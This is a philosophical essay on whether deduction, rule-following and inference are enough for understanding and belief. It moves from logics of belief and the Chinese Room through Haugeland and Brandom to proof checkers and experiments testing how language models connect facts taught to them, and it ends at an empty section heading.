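In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) points out that anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would then know all its theorems. He connects this with a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how we can learn anything by deduction if the conclusion is already contained in the premises. Konolige's model avoids the difficulty by rejecting line 1. Its agent believes the sentences its rules produce, and learns something when it produces a new one. But the model avoids omniscience only if the rules are incomplete, because with complete rules and no limit on their use, the agent would again believe everything that follows from its beliefs.

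Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, keeps both notions. A person's explicit beliefs are those she actively holds, and her implicit beliefs include everything that follows from them. Every claim in the table is therefore an implicit belief of the reasoner, including the one it never derives. An implicit belief is much like what Levi calls a commitment, since a person can have it without ever thinking of it.

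In Levesque's logic, someone can explicitly believe sentences 1 and 2 without explicitly believing that the 14 takes the diversion. To allow this, he adds "situations", in which a claim can be both true and false, or neither. Sentence 2 can be read as "Either the bridge is not closed or the 14 takes the diversion." In a situation where "The bridge is closed" is both true and false, sentences 1 and 2 both hold even if the 14 doesn't take the diversion.

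Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, object that logics of explicit belief often fail to predict inferences that people obviously make. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs surely believes that Fido is a dog. Kaplan and Schubert suggest that a person believes whatever she can see to be true without conscious effort, given what she has learned. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will claim to have known the answer for years, even if they had never considered the question. Asked about 97, they have to work it out, and they will say they know it now.

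In other respects, Levesque's logic credits people with too many beliefs. In it, anyone who explicitly believes that the bridge is closed also explicitly believes that either the bridge is closed or the local caldera is resurgent, even if she has never heard of calderas. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern address this in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* by requiring that a person be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. This requirement is close to premise 2 of the two-part account, under which a person who has no grasp of a claim does not believe it.

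If we limit the number of rounds, a reasoner can acquire a new belief by being told something it already believes. Suppose we credit the one-round reasoner with believing whatever it can derive in one round. It then believes that the 14 takes the diversion. If somebody tells it so, it stores the sentence, and it now needs only one round to derive that the 14 is late. Kaplan and Schubert rule this out because they want one reasoner to be able to predict another's beliefs by running the same process on the beliefs it knows about. Before it was told, anyone who knew that the one-round reasoner believed sentence 3 and that the 14 takes the diversion would wrongly predict that it believed the 14 is late.

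Yet people often reach a conclusion only when somebody reminds them of what they already think, as Beth did when Ada went over the evidence about the butler. Kaplan and Schubert can reply that Beth had to reflect, and that their model covers only what people infer automatically. The one-round reasoner may still be the better model of someone in a hurry.

### Deriving a conclusion and inferring it

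Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic isn't a theory of how to reason. Implication is a relation between claims, whereas inference is a change in what somebody believes. In one of his examples, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard, she will see a box of Cheerios. She looks and doesn't see one. Her original belief and the fact that she is looking imply that she sees the box, but she would be foolish to infer that she does, so she gives up the original belief instead.

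The reasoner with three sentences can't do this. If a driver reports that the 14 is on time, it will store the report and go on deriving that the 14 is late. Its rules only add sentences, so it would need another procedure to decide what to delete. Harman also thought that people have good reason not to clutter their minds with trivial consequences. If the bridge is closed, it follows that the bridge is closed or the moon is square, but nobody benefits from inferring this. A person who reasons well has some sense of which consequences are worth drawing, and rules of deduction don't supply it.

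In *What is inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian adds that each step counts as an inference only if the person takes her premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason. One of his examples is a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he isn't inferring anything, because he doesn't take his enjoyment to be evidence of suffering.

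If taking premises to support a conclusion means believing that they do, the route-planning program doesn't do it. But then Carroll's problem returns, because the belief is a further premise, and the thinker would need another belief about how to use it. Boghossian is aware of this and treats taking as following a rule. He doesn't think rule-following can be explained in simpler terms, which makes it difficult to say what the program lacks. Its steps conform to a rule because engineers built the rule into it, while the depressive's thoughts conform to no rule that anyone would endorse.

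Kaplan and Schubert's examples make the condition look demanding. A person who learns that Fido is a terrier believes at once that he is a dog, usually without thinking about what supports what. Boghossian can reply that she takes the support for granted, or that such an automatic step isn't inference in his sense. If she takes it for granted, then taking need not be conscious, and we would need another reason to deny that the program does it. If the step isn't inference in his sense, then neither are many of the connections between people's beliefs, and premise 3 of the two-part account can't require it for every connection.

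The safest description is that the program derives conclusions, which leaves open whether it infers them. Seeing why a conclusion follows requires something that neither of the two rules provides.

### Understanding as an ability

Two recent accounts of understanding make a stronger case for deduction. Both treat understanding as an ability, though they are about understanding a thing, or why something is so, rather than grasping a single claim.

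In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that a person understands a thing if she could modify her mental representation of it in small ways to produce another that helps her draw good inferences about the thing or deal with it effectively. How good the inferences must be, and which modifications matter, depends on the context. A bus planner understands the network in this sense if she can change one detail in her mental picture of it, such as whether a bridge is open, and work out what would happen to the buses.

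If an engineer changes the bridge's row in a plain database, she only gets a different row. If she changes one of Aunt Bertha's replies, the new reply clashes with all the others. If she changes one sentence in the route-planning program, the program deduces a new and coherent set of conclusions about the buses. Deduction, unlike storage alone, makes it possible to use a modified representation, and on Wilkenfeld's account that is a large part of understanding.

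Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists the abilities of someone who understands why a claim is true. Suppose the 14 is late because the bridge is closed. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the closure that the 14 is late, and given the delay, she can name the closure as the reason. She can also draw such conclusions and give such reasons in similar cases, for example when a tunnel closes on the route of the 9. Someone who has merely heard from a friend that the 14 is late because of the bridge may know this and still be unable to connect the tunnel closure with a delay to the 9.

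The program would do well on some of these tests. Given a general rule about closures, it can draw the conclusion about the 14 and the similar one about the 9. With a little more programming, it could search backwards from a delay and print the stored sentences that imply it. But a derivation isn't always an explanation. If the 14 is late only when the bridge is closed, one can deduce the closure from the delay as well as the delay from the closure, yet the late bus doesn't explain why the bridge is closed. The program would need information about which fact explains the other, and the rules of deduction don't supply it.

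Block's machine is also a problem for Hills's list if we treat the list as a set of behavioural tests. Its programmers would have stored excellent explanations of every delay, in Aunt Bertha's own words. Wilkenfeld's account excludes the machine more easily, because a small change to its records would not produce useful answers about a changed bus network. To exclude the machine, an ability has to include how the system produces its answers.

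Thórisson and Kremelberg, in *Do Machines Understand?*, propose similar tests for artificial agents. An agent that understands something should be able to predict how that thing behaves, achieve goals involving it, explain it, and create or re-create it. They point out that an agent could complete a task by following a list of instructions without understanding anything, and that an agent with understanding might fail for unrelated reasons. They also think that general understanding takes more than deduction, and that a system with it builds models of how things cause one another, checks them against experience and uses what it already knows to improve them.

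That seems right for an expert's understanding of a subject, but grasping a claim requires less. People with severe amnesia may be unable to learn any new facts about the buses, yet they still understand what it means for a bridge to be closed. They keep the ability to use the claim, to say what would follow from it and what would count against it. A system that deduces has at least part of this ability, unlike one that only stores claims, and this is the best reason to think that deduction contributes to understanding.

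Wilkenfeld's definition requires the representation to be of the thing understood, and deduction can't meet that requirement by itself. The program's conclusions would be just as valid if we replaced every occurrence of "bridge" with "gleeb", and nothing in its two rules connects either word to the structure that crosses the river.

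## Whether deduction is enough for understanding

Some philosophers would conclude from the example of "gleeb" that "bridge" doesn't mean anything to the route-planning program either. Others think that a word's inferential connections determine its meaning. On their view, if "gleeb" had every connection that "bridge" has for us, it would mean the same as "bridge", and the program's only problem is that it has so few of those connections.

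### The case for yes

1. What a state means depends only on its role in inference, that is, on what leads to it and what it leads to.
2. A system that makes the right inferences has states with the right roles.
3. So its states mean what the corresponding states of a person mean.
4. A system understands a claim if it has a state with that meaning and uses it accordingly.
5. So a system that makes the right inferences understands.

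Line 1 is most plausible for logical words. Someone who infers "A" and "B" from "A and B", and "A and B" from the two separately, seems to know all there is to know about "and". In 1960 Arthur Prior tested this idea with an invented word, "tonk". One rule lets a speaker infer "A tonk B" from "A", and another lets her infer "B" from "A tonk B". From "The bridge is closed" she can infer "The bridge is closed tonk the moon is square", and from that "The moon is square". Since she could derive anything this way, "tonk" doesn't seem to mean anything, although its rules are as definite as those for "and". Nuel Belnap replied that rules give a new word a meaning only if every conclusion they let people derive without that word could already be derived before the word was added. A defender of line 1 therefore has to say which inferences are the right ones.

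William Rapaport argues in *Syntactic semantics* (1988) that deduction is enough for understanding, because the semantics a system needs to understand a language is itself symbol manipulation, which computers can do. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that, for Rapaport, we understand one domain in terms of another. A tourist, for example, understands a map in terms of the streets she has walked. The streets aren't in her head, so she compares her representation of the map with her representation of the streets. Both are internal, and relations among representations within one system are syntax. Understanding each domain in terms of another can't go on forever, so Rapaport holds that the chain ends in a domain the thinker understands only in its own terms.

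The tourist can compare the map with the streets only through her representations, but those representations are of these particular streets partly because the streets caused them. This causal relation connects something in her head to something outside it. Rapaport can answer that he wants to explain understanding from the thinker's own point of view, from which she has only her representations to work with.

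Aaron Sloman, in *What enables a machine to understand?* (1985), lists about a dozen conditions typical of using symbols with understanding and asks which of them a machine could meet. Making inferences is one, along with building complex symbols whose meaning depends on their parts, noticing that two stored descriptions conflict and finding out which to reject, extending the language, and using symbols to set goals. Ordinary computers already met several of these conditions in 1985. For example, when an instruction contains the address of a memory location, the computer accesses that location, so Sloman thinks the address refers to something for the computer itself and not just for its programmer. Different animals and machines meet different subsets of the conditions, and he thinks it is pointless to ask which subset is real understanding.

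Sloman also points out a difficulty for line 1. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this an "and" circuit because they read 1 as "true", but they could also read 0 as "true".

| Inputs | Output | Reading 1 as "true" | Reading 0 as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | True and true give true | False and false give false |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | True and false give false | False and true give true |
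| 0 and 0 | 0 | False and false give false | True and true give true |

On the second reading, the circuit computes "or". If we also swap the readings of all the other operations, everything the computer does fits both interpretations equally well. Neither storing sentences nor deriving conclusions settles which interpretation is correct, because a system can store falsehoods as well as truths, and any rule that carries truth from premises to conclusion also carries falsity from conclusion to premises. Sloman thinks the difference comes from what else the system does. It might check its stored claims and keep the ones that survive, or it might have desires that true beliefs generally help it satisfy. If he is right, even "and" gets its meaning partly from something other than deduction.

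Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024), in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, deny that simple reasoning programs understand. Their example is a system that stores the fact that a dog is an animal and the rule that every animal is a living being. When a user asks for a living being, it returns "dog". They say the system doesn't understand because it only searches what an engineer put in and can't adapt when the world changes. But no engineer put in the claim that a dog is a living being, and a person who has stopped learning still understands what she already knows. They also say that understanding requires intuition, which they define as the ability to understand or perceive something immediately through an irrational process. This definition is circular because it uses the word "understand", and someone who thinks deduction is enough for understanding has no reason to accept it.

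### Schank's program and the Chinese Room

The best-known argument that deduction isn't enough for understanding began as a response to a program that made inferences. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it will answer no, even though this isn't in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it had a "script", a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. This isn't strictly deduction, since the man might have taken a few bites first. So if Searle's argument works against Schank's program, it works against systems that do more than deduce, and not just against those that store sentences.

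Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for matching symbols across the batches by shape and for choosing which symbols to pass out of the room. Though he doesn't know it, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is also given stories in English and answers questions about them in the ordinary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows.

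1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then any system that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he says the computer has no understanding at all, like a car or an adding machine.

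The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program. The system also includes the rules, the scripts and the scratch paper, and as a whole it might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), the reply is right that the system's failure to understand doesn't follow from Searle's, but his opponents still have to explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

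Searle answers that he could memorise all the rules and scripts and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. He says that if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step is doubtful, because a part of a person can do things the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, compares the man who has memorised the rules to a computer running an interpreter, which is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. An interpreter can run a chess program without containing any information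 about chess.

David Cole makes the same point with sample questions. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will fit whatever person the program describes, not Searle. So if the process creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding isn't Searle's, and we should expect him not to notice it. This also weakens an argument in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which compares Searle's response to a joke in English with his response to the same joke in Chinese. He gets only the English one, but this doesn't show whether the process creates understanding that isn't his.

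Searle also objects that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove, since the only reason to think the system understands is that it gives the right answers. He adds that the reply would make his stomach a candidate for understanding, because the stomach can also be described as processing information. A defender of the case for yes can answer that the program has states that lead from a burned hamburger and an unpaid bill to an uneaten meal, as a reader's beliefs do, and that nobody has found such states in a stomach. But this answer relies on line 1, that inferential role is all there is to meaning, which Searle would reject. The Chinese Room shows that a person can carry out a program without understanding what the program is about, but neither it nor the systems reply shows whether the system understands.

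Schank later came to agree with Searle. In 1978 he said that by "understand" he meant that his program could build a causal chain representing what happened in a story. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that no computer could understand what somebody told it.

### Symbols linked only to symbols

Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to other entries. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), Fred Dretske had argued that computers can't even add, because what the symbols mean to us doesn't affect what the machines do with them.

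The sentences in the route-planning program can be reinterpreted so that they are about plumbing. "The bridge is closed" can be read as "The valve is shut", "The 14 takes the diversion" as "The water takes the bypass", and "The 14 is late" as "The tank fills slowly". Every derivation that worked for buses still works under this reading, and nothing in the program makes it about buses rather than plumbing.

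More sentences would rule out the plumbing interpretation, but not every alternative. Suppose "the bridge" names the library, "the library" names the bridge, and "is closed" applies to either of them just when the other is closed. "The bridge is closed" is then about the library, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. If we adjust every other word in the same way, all the true sentences stay true and all the good inferences stay good. Hilary Putnam used a general version of this argument to show that fixing the truth of whole sentences doesn't fix what their words refer to.

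Defenders of inferential role can reply that the role also includes links to perception and action. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars described moves into language, as when someone sees the barrier down and concludes that the bridge is closed, and moves out of it, as when she concludes that she should turn round and does so. Suppose that engineers wire the program to the barrier at one end and to the signs on the buses at the other. The plumbing interpretation no longer fits, because the barrier triggers the entry, not a valve. One could still ask whether the entry is about the bridge or only about the barrier. The inferences help answer this, because if the program also has the rule that a stuck barrier doesn't stop traffic, its entry tracks the closure better than it tracks the barrier.

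This is close to what Searle calls the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs. He answers that the cameras would only send the man in the room more symbols, and that he wouldn't know that some of the symbols he passed out were moving the robot's legs. But this again argues that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. As Jerry Fodor pointed out, it may show that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, but it doesn't show that there is no right kind. Searle's stronger point is that anyone who makes the robot reply admits that manipulating symbols, and therefore deduction, isn't enough for understanding claims about bridges and hamburgers.

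Some philosophers would say that understanding depends on a system's history as well as its present connections to the world. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of it. The copy walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice no difference. Davidson held that the copy means nothing by "house", because it never learned the word from houses. This is hard to accept, since the copy can find the house, describe it and repair its roof. If Davidson is right, even inferences that start in perception and end in action aren't enough for understanding without the right history.

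Sloman argues that the links can be indirect. He compares a program that has cameras and mechanical arms with one that is otherwise the same but can only exchange text. He likens the second to a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen. She can think about the Tower of London because other people's words connect her to it. Without any such link, Sloman says, a thinker could have thoughts about some possible world that fits its descriptions, but not about ours. By this standard, a language model trained only on text is linked to the world through the people who wrote the text, many of whom had seen the bridge.

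Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, go further and question whether language models need to represent the world at all. They propose Brandom's theory, which explains meaning by norms of inference rather than by reference, as the best account of what a model's output means. They reject the rival view, that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it is true, partly because it would imply that models produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. This argument would not persuade Harnad and Dretske, who would readily accept that implication. Brandom's theory is also an awkward fit for language models, because it follows Sellars in counting perception and action among the moves that give claims their content.

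### Computers that don't give a damn

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. One of his examples is a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later suggests they forget the past, the snake refuses, because neither of them can forget what he has lost. A reader who didn't understand why a dead son matters more than a missing tail could draw many correct conclusions from the story and still miss its point.

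Haugeland's claim is about a system to which nothing matters at all. The claim is consistent with a reader understanding something she doesn't care about, as a bored proofreader might understand a report on drainage.

Haugeland later gave a more general argument, which he summarises in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with the philosopher Costas Pagondiotis. They discuss what it takes for a system to have meaning of its own, rather than meaning somebody else has given it. Put as premises, the argument is roughly as follows.

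1. A claim is about something only if it can be wrong, in a way that depends on the thing it is about.
2. Claims can be wrong in this way only for thinkers who put them at risk and care when the results conflict with them.
3. Caring about such conflicts includes being ready, if all attempts to resolve them fail, to give up the whole theory.
4. Computers are incapable of such responsibility.
5. So nothing in a computer is about anything, except in the sense that a printed page is.

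Haugeland models lines 2 and 3 on science. A theory rules out some possible experimental results, so conflict is always possible. Scientists usually resolve a conflict by finding a mistake or adjusting a detail. Occasionally nothing works, and they have to consider abandoning the theory. In his view, astrologers avoid such crises because they never risk a conflict with results.

If Haugeland is right, nobody could grasp anything without having some commitments, and the two-part account would be wrong to treat grasp and commitment as separate components. But a thinker might still understand a particular claim without being committed to it. The mathematician who supposes that √2 is a fraction understands her supposition, and Haugeland can say that this is because she cares about getting other things right. He only has to deny that a system with no commitments at all could understand anything.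 So premise 4 of the two-part account, that a thinker can grasp a claim without believing it, can still be true of individual claims.

Line 2 is the most original and least secure part of the argument. A thermometer can be wrong about the temperature even though it can't care about being right. Haugeland could reply that it is wrong only because we built it for a purpose, but a frog that snaps at a pellet has also made a mistake, and nobody built the frog for a purpose. He might answer that the frog has a more primitive kind of meaning, since he describes the kind he is discussing as distinctive of people, as far as anyone knows.

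To support line 4, Haugeland says that a person can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. This repeats the mistake he finds in Searle. In the same interview, he dismisses the Chinese Room, saying that nobody ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese, only that the whole system might. Similarly, a processor can't refuse an instruction, but it doesn't follow that a system containing it can't refuse a request. A person can refuse a request even though their neurons can't refuse to fire. Haugeland considers the suggestion that people who refuse an order out of conscience are following a higher-priority rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile", but that isn't an argument against it.

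Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reconsiders the 1979 essay in light of large language models and reads it through Martin Heidegger's philosophy. He argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and he contrasts additive accounts of understanding with transformative ones. On an additive account, engineers could start with a system that makes inferences and add whatever is missing, such as cameras or preferences. Transformative accounts hold that caring changes the other abilities themselves, so that drawing a conclusion is a different activity for a creature to which the conclusion matters.

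Sloman agrees that human understanding involves information that matters to us, but he thinks a machine could have this too if it had modules that generated and compared motives. He thinks a machine without these modules could still understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", though he wouldn't trust it to run a company or look after children.

Some neurological patients seem to fit Sloman's picture better than Lemelin's. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who could sit for hours doing nothing and who reported that their minds were blank. They seemed to want nothing, but they answered questions sensibly and their intelligence was largely intact. If caring transformed every other ability, losing it should damage understanding much more than this. Lemelin could reply that these patients learned what words mean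 when things still mattered to them, and that they hadn't completely lost the capacity to care. Their cases therefore show that a person can go on understanding while caring very little about anything, but not that she could have come to understand in that state.

### Whether simpler abilities could add up to talking

Whatever understanding consists in, a computer program has to build it out of operations that involve no understanding, such as comparing two symbols. Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, thinks this is the right place to look for a limit on what programs can do. He asks whether the ability to use a language can be broken down the way long division can, and considers it misleading to ask whether thinking is symbol manipulation. Anyone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by following a fixed procedure, and people can learn to multiply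 and subtract without being able to divide. Brandom wants to know whether a procedure could likewise produce the ability to talk by combining abilities that a creature without language could have.

He suspects that there aren't, because of how speakers update their beliefs. Learning that the bridge is closed should change what the commuter thinks about the bus, but not what she thinks about her shoe size. To update well, she has to ignore nearly everything. Language makes this harder because it lets people define endless new properties. Fodor, for example, called a particle a "fridgeon" if his fridge was on. Whenever his fridge came on, every floor in the world became made of fridgeons, but that gave people no reason to doubt that they could walk on them.

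1. Anyone who can talk must be able to ignore countless properties like that of being a fridgeon when they are irrelevant.
2. Nobody can ignore what she can't attend to.
3. Only a creature with language can attend to such properties.
4. So only a creature with language has the ability to ignore them.
5. So there is no reason to expect that a procedure could build this ability out of abilities that creatures without language have.

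Brandom says this argument isn't conclusive, and the step to line 5 is weak. Only someone who can divide can check a long division for mistakes, but that ability may still consist of multiplication and subtraction. He needs a further reason to think that sorting relevant properties from irrelevant ones is different. The history of artificial intelligence used to provide one. Haugeland cites a sentence that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel discussed in 1960, "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens. A program could store the sizes of all three objects and still have no way to tell that size, among all its other facts, was relevant. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", "pen" might mean a fountain pen after all. Haugeland says a generation of work on this problem produced dismal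 results.

Brandom thinks children learn to talk through training rather than by following an algorithm. A person who can draw horses can learn through practice to draw faces, although nobody can specify in advance a procedure that leads from one ability to the other. He thinks the success of training depends on accidental facts about the creature, whereas an algorithm would work for anything that had the basic abilities.

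Language models make it hard to keep these two routes apart. Engineers train a model without knowing how it will come to tell one kind of pen from another. But after training, the model is a fixed procedure for multiplying, adding and comparing numbers, and a pocket calculator can do those things but can't talk. If a language model can talk, then the ability to talk breaks down into simpler abilities, and training was just the way to find out how. Brandom could reply that a model doesn't really talk because it isn't answerable for what it prints. But he also says in the lecture that there is no point in denying that something talks if it can't be told apart from other speakers in any conversation, however long and wide-ranging. So he would have to find a difference that shows up in what the model does.

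### Proof checkers

The case that deduction is enough for understanding should be strongest in mathematics, because the grounding problem seems least serious there. Nobody has seen a prime number, and no sensor could detect one. If a word's inferential role is ever enough to give it meaning, it should be enough for "prime".

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a program that checks proofs. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules. Apart from rare bugs, the kernel never accepts an invalid step, whereas every human mathematician sometimes does. Yet few people would say that the kernel understands the theorems.

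A defender of line 1 could insist that the checker does understand, but a better response is that it has only a small part of the inferential role. It tests steps that somebody else proposes and never draws conclusions from a theorem unprompted. A person who could tell valid steps from invalid ones but never took any herself wouldn't understand much mathematics either. This response excludes the kernel, but it also means that following rules of deduction perfectly isn't the same as making the right inferences, because the rules don't determine which steps are worth taking, as Harman's point about trivial consequences showed.

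Lean also shows how much depends on the people who write the definitions. In its main mathematical library, any number divided by zero is zero. The developers chose this convention because it saves trouble elsewhere, and it does no harm as long as users remember it. On the inferential view, Lean's division symbol means something slightly different from the one in a school textbook, which seems right. But the kernel can't detect the difference, and a mathematician who forgot the convention could prove a theorem that didn't mean what she thought.

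Haugeland's view gives a different reason for denying that the kernel understands, which is that it doesn't give a damn. If a user enters contradictory axioms in Lean, the kernel will approve a proof of the contradiction, and then a proof of anything else. Gottlob Frege responded to a contradiction very differently. He had spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be the laws of logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that one of those laws led to a contradiction. Frege acknowledged the problem at once, tried to repair the law, and eventually gave up the project. But engineers could make a system stop at a contradiction, trace it to an axiom and try weaker ones. Such a system would do much of what Frege did, and someone who still denied that it understood would have to explain what Frege's distress added to his understanding.

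### What mathematicians mean by understanding

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking nearly two thousand cases that nobody could have worked through by hand. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston thought that the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought that people also wanted to understand the proof. Thurston listed several ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, and as what one sees when zooming in with a microscope. These all fit the same formal definition, but he thought that a person had to work to combine them, and that each helped with different problems.

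Peter Scholze's experience is an even clearer case of proof without understanding. In 2020 Scholze, who had won the Fields Medal two years earlier, asked for help in checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had doubts about the argument. A team led by Johan Commelin translated the central part of the proof into Lean within about six months. Scholze then wrote that he had not understood why the argument worked when he posed the challenge, and that the formalisation had helped him see the main idea. He had understood what the theorem said and written out a correct deduction of it without understanding why it was true, so deduction isn't enough for that kind of understanding even in a person. He gained the understanding from working with the people who were writing the formal proof, not from Lean's check of the proof.

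Some systems now find proofs as well as check them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trains a language model to propose steps and uses Lean to check them. In 2024 DeepMind tested it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which people first translated into Lean's language by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, though some took it up to three days, and a companion system solved a fourth. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was impressed that AlphaProof had found a construction that was far from obvious. By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs whose arguments no mathematician had known.

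Such systems can choose among valid steps, which the kernel can't do. They also make it much less plausible that only a system that cares, in Haugeland's sense, could find its way through a hard problem. But finding a new proof isn't by itself evidence that a system understands why the theorem is true, because Scholze's own proof wasn't evidence that he did. Passing the tests that Alison Hills proposes for people would be better evidence. The system could be asked to explain the main idea in several ways, say which assumptions the proof needs, and adapt the argument to a neighbouring problem. If it did all this reliably, it would meet the standards mathematicians apply to each other, and any remaining reason to deny that it understood the theorem would have to come from Searle's view of programs or Haugeland's view of caring.

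## How far language models connect what they are taught

Researchers can test a language model's grasp of an ordinary claim much as a mathematician tests a student's grasp of a theorem. For example, they teach the model that cakes bake at 450°F and then see what else changes in its answers. What this shows about belief depends on whether belief requires only the right behaviour or also the right internal state.

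### Behaviour and inner states

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that whether a person has a belief depends only on facts near the surface. These include what they would say, do, consciously experience and go on to infer, but not their neurons or the low-level design of their mind. He imagines two people, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous and have all the same reactions, though their minds work differently inside. If we said that only Trina "believes" the dungarees are hideous, we would soon want a word for what she and Jordan have in common, and we would use that word more often than "believes".

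Because conscious experience is part of this surface, a model without any would be at best a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief\*", which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a model believes\* that the bridge is closed if it meets five conditions:

1. It consistently says so when asked.
2. It often says so when the closure is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies the closure or says that it doesn't know.
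4. When the closure and its other beliefs\* plainly imply something that matters to its answer, it commonly states or uses that too.
5. All this is fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

The fourth condition is a form of inferential integration. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought models generally did not meet it. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded the element was cobalt. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and said the situation was changing fast.

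Block's imagined machine, with its stored replies from Aunt Bertha, could seem to meet these conditions for an hour at a time. Anyone who thinks it has no beliefs needs a standard for what happens inside it. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four such standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The standards apply to a pattern in a model's activations that seems to encode whether a claim is true. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the text in order to produce the next token.

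| Standard | What the pattern has to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly mark true claims as true, on subjects the model should know about |
| Coherence | Respect logic, for instance by not marking both a claim and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects |
| Use | Affect what the model does |

Accuracy alone is a weak test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes that separated true statements from false ones did badly when the statements contained "not", so they had presumably picked up something other than truth. Even together, the four standards require less than the commuter's grasp of the closure, since a pattern could be consistent under negation without connecting the bridge to any bus.

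### Claims that stayed where training put them

Early experiments found few connections. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small set of texts stating invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the researchers asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real facts. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

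This looks almost as bad as Mrs. T's case, but the models could answer the reversed question when the original sentence was in the prompt. They could therefore make the inference, but they couldn't retrieve the stored claim when the question began from its other end.

Editing a model's weights directly had a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether editing one fact also changed a model's answers about facts that follow from it. If an edit adds a son to Johnny Depp's family, for example, answers about his daughter's siblings should include the new brother. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

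Researchers have since found ways around the reversal problem. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) put a model's training documents in its prompt, had it draw conclusions from them, and added those conclusions to the training data. Both methods work, but they put the missing connection into the data, so they don't show that a model makes such connections on its own as it learns.

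### Twenty-four false claims

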